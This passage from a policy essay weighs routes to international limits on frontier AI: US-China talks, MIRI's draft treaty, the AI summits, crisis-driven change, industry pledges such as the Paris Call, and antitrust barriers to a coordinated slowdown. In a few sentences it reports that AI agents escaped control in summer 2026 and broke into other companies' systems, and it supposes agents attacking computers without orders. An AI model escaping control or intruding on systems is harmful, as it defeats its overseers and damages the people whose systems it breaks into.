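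The United States signed the convention on the first day, along with Britain and the European Union, but has not ratified it. The concessions therefore secured its signature without binding it, and they remain in the text for everyone else. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It still lacked these a year after opening for signature, despite the low threshold and flexible terms, so the great powers were not solely to blame for the delay.

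The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty refused the exceptions the United States wanted and kept a clear rule for the states that joined. That was probably the better choice for landmines, because each member's compliance saved lives whatever the United States did. But a strict treaty limiting frontier AI training would restrain almost nobody if the United States and China stayed out, because middle powers do little of that training.

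In an AI treaty, middle powers could set different conditions for the two kinds of duty to take effect. Testing, incident reporting and access for evaluators could apply to members as soon as a modest number had ratified. Limits on training could wait until the United States and China had both ratified. Members would then not have to weaken the limits in the hope of an American signature, or observe them while neither leading power did. But either power could keep the limits from ever taking effect by not ratifying.

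## Should the United States and China agree first, or should everyone negotiate together?

A limit on training frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China. The two governments could agree on a limit first and bring in other states later, or all governments could negotiate one together from the start. This choice affects who writes the rules and how strict they are, and it could determine whether they take effect in time.

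### Two ways to begin

Two governments can usually make a deal faster than 193 can, and the United States and China could stop most frontier development by themselves. In 1963, for example, after years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other states later signed it. The three governments agreed quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which had caused the worst disputes over inspections. France and China, which were still developing their own weapons, refused to join, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later.

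The main objection to the United States and China agreeing first is that they can ignore everyone else's interests. Suppose a third state would lose 2 by accepting a rule, and its acceptance would be worth 5 to the two powers together. If it takes part from the start, it can withhold its consent until they pay it between 2 and 5. If the two powers agree first and threaten outsiders with a penalty of 3, the third state joins without payment and ends up 2 worse off than before the agreement. Its government then has little reason to enforce the rule well and may look for a rival group to join. Pakistan raised the same worry when it warned about gatekeeping.

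Broad talks give such states a say. They can also allow a deal that the two powers could not reach alone. If the leading power expects to win the race, it may need a concession before it joins, and other states could add market access or chipmaking tools to whatever the weaker power can offer.

But every additional government can also make demands. About 160 states negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a single package from 1973 to 1982. The United States voted against it because of its rules on seabed mining. It follows most of the convention but still has not joined, even though other governments changed those rules in 1994 to meet such objections. Frontier AI is changing too fast for negotiations to take nine years.

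The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a committee of other states in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons then obtained changes, including the promise of disarmament talks and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4 in June 1968, less than a year after the two powers presented their drafts. However, China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

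### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to wipe out humanity, has published a detailed plan for an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

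The draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a strict limit given that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with about four times as much. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Owners must keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The largest cluster exempt from this rule, running at half its maximum speed, would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

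An Executive Council governs the coalition, and at first the United States and China are its only members. The council makes new decisions by consensus. A technical body under the council tracks chips, inspects facilities and proposes changes to the rules, but either government can veto what it does. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

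Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that the coalition can change its rules quickly. If each member had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary change, two members would both approve it 81 per cent of the time, but ten would all approve it only 35 per cent of the time. The council can admit other states, probably those with great power or special leverage over AI development, and it can invite governments to its discussions without giving them a vote.

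Membership of the coalition should be as wide as possible. According to the proposal, an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so the core would have about that long to bring in everyone who mattered. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could sanction states that stayed out, and would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project.

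This is the penalty on outsiders described in the section on clubs, but imposed by both leading powers. That removes the greatest weakness of a middle-power club, because a state shut out by the United States could not turn to China, and few governments could hold out against both for long.

The same feature makes the plan hard to defend as fair. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. France would have no vote on the council unless the two powers admitted it. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the board of governors in the nuclear inspection system, but that board has 35 member states, none with a veto. They argue that voting power should reflect the fact that no agreement can work without the United States and China.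 That is a reason to give the two countries a veto over limits on their own labs, but not to let them alone approve training runs in France.

Requiring consensus between two rivals also creates a risk that the council will deadlock and leave the old thresholds in force after they have become too weak. The proposal cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce what once took nine times as much. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but it is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. The coalition might therefore need to lower its thresholds when one of the two governments prefers to keep them.

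Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as political support grows.

### Would rivals act like wartime allies?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a costly agreement between the United States and China to past military alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, the Western powers joined the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. These alliances formed because each partner feared the common enemy more than it feared the other. The essay adds that governments will spend a great deal to survive. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP.

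The essay concedes that the threat from superintelligence may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. It predicts that the threat will become clearer with time, and suggests that people could come to see a data centre full of superhuman systems as a hostile foreign power.

The need for a clear threat is a serious problem for the analogy, because governments have often failed to unite until an enemy attacked them. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed an alliance against Germany. They did not trust each other enough to conclude one, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead. The Soviet Union joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941. Counting only the alliances that formed leaves out failures like this and makes cooperation between rivals look more likely than it is. With superintelligence, it might be too late to respond once an attack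 has happened.

Even more important, the threat comes from the partners' own labs. The American and Chinese governments both hope to benefit from those labs' most advanced systems, whereas no Allied government hoped to own the German army. Under an AI halt, each would have to give up a project it considered valuable and trust its rival to do the same. The wartime allies did not need this kind of trust. The United States could see that Soviet troops were fighting Germany, and it did not share its atomic bomb project with Moscow, which learned about it from spies. A halt would require the partners to open that kind of project to each other.

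The alliances were also short. The one against Germany lasted about four years, and its members became rivals again soon after they won. Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while both sides were still at war with Japan. MIRI's halt might have to last for decades without any victory, while the temptation to cheat grew.

The analogy shows that two sides that deeply mistrust each other can still cooperate if both are afraid enough. But it gives little guidance on how they would become afraid in time, or how they would keep an agreement that required inspections.

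### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but not about a halt. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 that Beijing had confirmed plans for a formal AI dialogue after President Trump's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's Commerce Ministry, reports that the first round took place in the United States in September as part of regular trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

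According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, using the trade teams is practical because they meet often and have a fairly stable relationship, and they would probably steer the dialogue towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. Trade negotiators can more easily exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips. But if trade relations break down, the AI dialogue may stop too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

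#### In writing

After President Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, each government published its own summary of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI, which match closely. The two countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November or earlier, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government referred to AI.

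These passages neither define an incident nor limit what either country may build. In mid-November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers without anyone having ordered it.

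#### In speeches and interviews

Officials have gone further in what they say, but in different directions. At the Security Council on 23 September, Trump's science adviser warned against any drift towards global governance. The next day Xi told Trump that their countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

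On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be useful and need not expose model weights. But Bessent was describing an expectation, not a commitment by both governments.

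Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. But on the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, though that would still rule out most of what a treaty on frontier AI would contain.

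The understanding on military AI rests on what Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November; no written statement from the talks included it, VOA reported. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer's approval of a machine's recommendation within a few seconds counts as human involvement. After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than that statement but is easier to deny or reinterpret.

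#### Cooperation and chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to Mint, the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. In principle, Bessent could therefore offer looser controls in return for safety measures. But he has argued that American labs must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that he does not want to trade that lead away.

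Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, Asia Times (2026) reported. If they are right, forming a wide coalition first helped bring the United States and China together. But the two governments had agreed on a dialogue in May, before those partnerships, and state media have a reason to credit China's diplomacy.

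United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What wide participation produced at the AI summits

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain come closest to testing wide participation on frontier AI. Their declarations were not binding, but they show what governments were willing to endorse together.

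| Summit | Countries that endorsed the main text | The two powers | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 and the European Union | Both signed | Serious risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 and the European Union | The United States signed, China did not | Thresholds for severe risks, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | China signed, the United States did not | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
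| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Both signed | Access, development and voluntary cooperation |

The number of countries roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, and the subject moved away from dangerous capabilities. The hosts' name for the meeting changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Impact Summit. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work out the point at which a model's risks would become severe, but the Paris declaration did not take this up. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, but it required very little of them.

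This fits the argument that talks among many countries dilute a text, and the UN's Global Dialogue showed a similar tendency. But more changed between the summits than the number of countries. Each host chose the subject of its summit, and France and India cared more about investment and development than Britain had. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. A summit with 28 countries in February 2025 might have dropped frontier safety just as quickly.

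Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, puts more weight on who controlled the issue. He argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the British officials behind the series lost control of it once other governments began to care about AI and form their own ideas about it. If he is right, the dilution was partly a result of success, because a small group of specialists could keep the subject narrow only while most governments thought it unimportant. A binding agreement would need the attention of presidents and finance ministers.

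The Bletchley summit also shows that there is a middle option between a core and a wide group. Britain invited a limited number of countries, including the United States, China and developing countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, and got a declaration that focused on frontier risk. But the parties made no commitments they would find difficult, so although the summit is good evidence that a medium-sized group can agree on what the problem is, it provides little evidence that such a group could agree on limits.

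### Does either power have a reason to agree?

Leicht thinks the main obstacle, whether a core or a wide group negotiates, is that no large AI power has an incentive to offer a deal the others could accept. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he points out that the United States can regulate its own labs without a treaty and that inspections would expose secrets. Washington has no AI standard that it wants other countries to adopt, and it prefers to fight foreign rules with threats. An initiative led by China would make the United States suspicious of any government that supported it. Middle powers have little leverage, and the leading powers may suspect them of using safety talks to catch up.

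He adds that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for and what is dangerous about it, so a compromise can be out of date before anyone signs it. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on a minor subject. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government reopened agreements that officials had already made, and the law nearly failed. A treaty would take longer and involve more governments.

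The 2026 talks fit much of this account. Leicht expected the United States to limit itself to hard bilateral bargaining, and its dialogue with China is bilateral and runs through the trade negotiators. He also expected agreements to be "narrow, transactional, and reactive", and a channel for reporting incidents fits that description.

Leicht's claim about incentives is too strong, though. An American law can restrain American labs, but it cannot stop a Chinese lab from losing control of a system that then spreads across borders. If one careless developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe, each power has a reason to want the other's labs restrained, and it can probably get that only by accepting restraint itself. The underlying disagreement is about how likely such a catastrophe is. A government that considers it remote has little to gain from an agreement, as Leicht says, but a government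 that believes Scher and colleagues has a very strong reason to seek one. Governments' incentives could therefore change quickly if their beliefs about the risk did.

Leicht himself gives the 1922 naval agreement as an example of incentives changing. The main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need to continue it. Only five states signed, and they did not have to wait for a worldwide treaty because they owned nearly all the battleships. But they then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI agreement between two powers could fail in similar ways if labs found methods that the limits did not cover or one government decided that its share was too small.

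### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

In their Chatham House paper of March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. In the scenario they describe, a visible disaster draws sustained attention and changes leaders' views on whether acting is worthwhile. Power shifts temporarily to a few officials or experts, who can get past opponents that would normally block a decision. The opportunity ends when attention moves on or the affected interests recover.

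According to the paper, whether a crisis leads to effective rules depends on how leaders present it, whether people accept the authority of those in charge, whether institutions for cooperation already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The 2020 pandemic was a huge disaster, but the paper describes the international response as disjointed.

In summer 2026, AI agents escaped control and broke into other companies' systems. These incidents are an early test of whether such events lead governments to accept binding international limits on frontier AI. The Finnish-Norwegian call, the Paris declaration of November and the American-Chinese incident channel followed. The White House and AI companies also reached a voluntary domestic accord. By late November, the incidents had not led any government to accept a binding international limit.

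Even this list probably overstates the effect of the incidents. Beijing had already confirmed the dialogue with Washington in May, so the incidents cannot have caused it. They may have led the two governments to add the channel, which deals with this kind of event, but neither government has publicly explained why it wanted one.

Wilkinson and colleagues use the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 as an example. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Neither limited how states built or ran reactors. Even an accident that spread radiation across Europe at first produced only duties similar in kind to the incident channel, though the conventions had legal force and were open to every state. Chernobyl therefore gives little reason to expect an AI accident to lead directly to limits on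 training.

The four conditions in the Chatham House paper help explain the weak response. Governments did not agree that the incidents were a common threat. Støre compared the labs to arms companies that had lost control of their products, whereas Trump said in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed watching. No institution had the authority to order labs in several countries to stop. The commercial and military reasons for racing were as strong as before.

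If the theory's supporters can dismiss these incidents as too small, along with any other crisis that produces no agreement, no evidence could count against the theory. They should instead specify in advance what they expect to happen after a crisis. For example, if an accident caused deaths in several countries and the United States and China still refused any inspections a year later, the claim that a crisis can break the deadlock would look much weaker.

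A crisis could also make agreement harder. If investigators traced a major attack to a Chinese model, Washington might tighten chip controls, and Beijing might conclude that the attack was just an excuse for doing so. The chances of agreement would then depend largely on whether both governments accepted the same account of what had happened. A working channel for communicating about incidents and evaluators trusted by both sides could help them do that.

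The most serious objection to waiting for a crisis before acting is that people might not recover from the first big accident. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, a government that waits accepts that risk. Scher and colleagues want limits in place before labs train dangerous systems, because nobody can reliably predict at what scale the danger begins. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis now by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and building private channels between officials and between experts.

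Leicht also wants proposals ready in advance, but he thinks they should be narrow and separable, so that leaders in an emergency meeting can adopt one part without accepting the rest. MIRI's draft does not fit easily with this approach because its limits on chips, training and research depend on each other. A partial version might be easier to adopt in a crisis but leave a gap that a determined lab could exploit.

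The test ban of 1963 is a hopeful precedent for this kind of preparation. It followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both American and Soviet leaders. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban with Britain in August. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been working on the subject since 1958, so when their leaders wanted a deal, the negotiators already knew which parts the other side could accept.

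## Do coalitions of AI companies help or hinder international rules?

Companies cannot sign treaties or vote at the UN, but an agreement on frontier AI would have to change what a handful of them do. Companies influence negotiations mostly by lobbying their own governments and helping to write technical standards. Their chief executives also attend some of the meetings. Some met G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, and several joined President Macron's AI meeting in November, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

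A coalition of AI companies can make a treaty easier to write and to ratify. Companies know more about their models than governments do, and rivals can correct each other's claims. If they agree on one way to test a model, states can adopt it, and companies do not have to pass a different test in each country where they sell. Ratification is also less likely to fail if the companies have said publicly that they can accept the limits.

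But companies can also pool their money to fight a law, make pledges so that governments see less need to legislate, or propose rules that they already meet but smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Four AI companies launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and helps fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum sets no limits on AI development. Its work may have made it easier for labs and governments to discuss tests in the same terms, but it is hard to identify an international rule that resulted from it.

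The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had a clearer effect. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. The next day, ministers at the summit agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

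Some companies published their frameworks late, and others did not publish one. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute or impose a penalty.

Lawmakers nevertheless built on the idea. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for one. These measures are the best evidence that a voluntary pledge can lead to law. However, both measures share a weakness of the pledge, because companies still choose much of what their frameworks contain.

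### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

In July 2026, employees of rival AI labs jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. One version had 1,171 signatories, and more people signed later.

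The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea as companies. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI's support was conditional. It said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

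The statement asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this choice because people could sign without agreeing on when to act or how bad the risks were. The choice also hid disagreement among the signers. The Decoder reported that one Google employee who signed thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

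John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said the statement helped to establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that the others know it. A researcher who favours a slowdown may stay silent if she thinks her counterparts elsewhere would ignore her, but she can see from a public list of names that they share her concern. This shared knowledge matters because a lab has little reason to slow down unless it expects its rivals to do so too, although employees cannot commit their companies to a slowdown.

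#### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of development, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The second step depended on other companies and, in Amodei's view, on an official waiver from competition law.

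OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to bring in outside evaluators. He, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). None of the endorsements included a date, a limit on training or a penalty for carrying on.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and were working on an industry standards body. Hassabis had proposed an international standards body earlier in the year, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed him. Altman reportedly told his staff that the companies would have to create such a body without relying on Washington to lead. President Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax".

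A standards body could produce tests that governments later write into a treaty, much as the Seoul frameworks became law. It could also delay a treaty if officials decided that the industry had already dealt with the problem. The outcome would depend largely on whether independent experts and smaller companies could vote in the body, and whether it published its results.

#### The White House accord

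On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, each company would set up internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

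The accord contains no promise to negotiate with other countries. It probably makes international rules less urgent for the US government, which can now say it has an arrangement with its own companies. An auditor with real access could still be useful later, because a treaty would need people who already knew how to check a lab's records. But an auditor that the company selects and pays has a reason to avoid offending it, and foreign governments would have no particular reason to trust the findings.

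### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting on 9 November produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil-society groups also signed. Some reports count only seven companies, probably those whose executives attended.

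The text remains open to new signatories, but it is unclear whether any other state has joined. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of states and leaves out Sakana AI. All three states took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may include participants that did not sign. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the British prime minister's participation but does not mention him signing.

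#### What the signatories promised

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways to shut down models under their control. The shutdown commitment covers training and internal use, so it goes further than rules that apply only when a product goes on sale. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which could let a company decide that an evaluation is inappropriate.

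Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

Governments, researchers and developers jointly committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk, and to sharing information about serious incidents. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a public repository, and consider whether they need a new mechanism for cooperation.

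The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A company has promised very little in countries that have no such standards, while in countries with demanding ones it has publicly repeated that it will obey them.

#### Does it have teeth?

The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text sets no shared limits on risk, which makes it weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to set its own. *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* (Diario Huarpe) reports that it contains no sanctions or binding deadlines, and that no international authority can order a developer to suspend a model. CeSIA had made a similar criticism of the New Delhi summit text in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte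 pour l'IA*, which argued that companies would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles and called for an international agency to verify common red lines.

Governments published different versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's version and the Dutch version include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference has little practical effect because no version specifies who would do the verifying.

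The Call could still help if the signatories carry out its technical work. A shared classification of incidents would be useful to the US-China incident channel, whose public descriptions do not define an incident. It would also let a regulator in a small country compare test results across labs. Bessent took part in the meeting, so the US government may find the work useful even though it did not sign.

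### Why a pledge to slow down is unstable

A lab gives up relatively little by pledging to publish test results, but it could lose customers, investors and its lead by pledging to slow down. It would gain most if its rivals slowed down while it secretly continued.

Suppose four labs promise to slow down for a year. Each earns 10 a month while all four comply, or 120 over the full year. A lab that secretly breaks the promise earns 16 a month until the others find out. After that they all race, and each earns 7 a month because competition is more expensive. If the others take three months to detect cheating, a lab that cheats from the start earns 48 in those three months and 63 in the other nine. That totals 111, so the lab does better to comply.

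A lab's better choice changes as the year goes on. With six months left, complying is worth 60, while cheating is worth 48 plus 21, or 69. If detection takes three months, cheating is worth more than complying once fewer than nine months remain. The other labs can work this out too, so they may stop complying even earlier.

If embedded evaluators can detect cheating within one month, a lab would not benefit from cheating until fewer than three months of the pledge remain. Amodei's first step would therefore support his second. The labs could also make the pledge open-ended, so that nobody knew when its last months had begun.

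Evaluators inside the four labs could do nothing about a fifth lab that never joined. If that lab was six months behind, it could catch up during the year, and the members would have to give up either their lead or the pledge. Companies that sincerely want a slowdown therefore have a reason to ask governments for rules, because a law can require every lab in a country to comply and a treaty can extend the requirement to other countries.

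### What competition law allows

American antitrust law is another obstacle to agreements between AI companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for them, but weigh the harms and benefits of many other kinds of cooperation. A court could treat a promise to delay new models as a limit on output, or could decide that its safety purpose required weighing the harms and benefits.

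Good intentions may not protect AI labs from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978, a professional society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Labs arguing that racing is dangerous would have to explain why their case was different.

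AI companies that coordinate to slow development risk being sued. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to do so. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs allege harm to paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). The suit may fail, since publicly agreeing with an essay falls short of making a contract. But it gives executives a reason to be vague in public, when other labs and governments need to know exactly what they will do.

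In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter AI companies from testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so is clearly beneficial. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

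#### Do the labs need an exemption?

AI companies have disagreed about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They may both be right, because talking about safety is legally much easier than agreeing on a pace of development. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

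Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under an antitrust exemption. His company signed the Paris Call two months later, so he may object less to common rules when governments and smaller firms also take part.

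The Justice Department has invited labs to bring it specific concerns, and it can review a proposed collaboration and tell them whether it intends to mount a challenge. In 2014, the department and the FTC stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement is a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities but does not settle whether labs may coordinate their pace of development or release timing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors in November whether coordinated delays needed special protection.

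#### What permission would change

How well official permission protects companies from lawsuits depends on its form. Guidance or a favourable review would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but would not stop customers from suing. An act of Congress could protect companies from both kinds of lawsuit. The government can also supervise cooperation directly. In 2020, it used the Defense Production Act to let competing companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

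With permission, labs could exchange the information about planned training runs that they would need to verify a slowdown. But permission would not remove the incentive to cheat or oblige outsiders to take part. It also would not exempt labs from the European ban on agreements that restrict competition. And if labs could discuss the timing of releases, they could use those talks to protect their profits. The government could reduce this risk by sending observers, requiring the labs to publish what they agreed, and setting an expiry date for the permission.

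Under American law, companies may generally lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition, because the constitution protects the right to petition the government. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit all of them, even though antitrust law may bar them from agreeing on the same limit among themselves. This should push a coalition that wants a slowdown towards public rules.

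### Who is missing?

The companies in these groups change from one text to the next.

| | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
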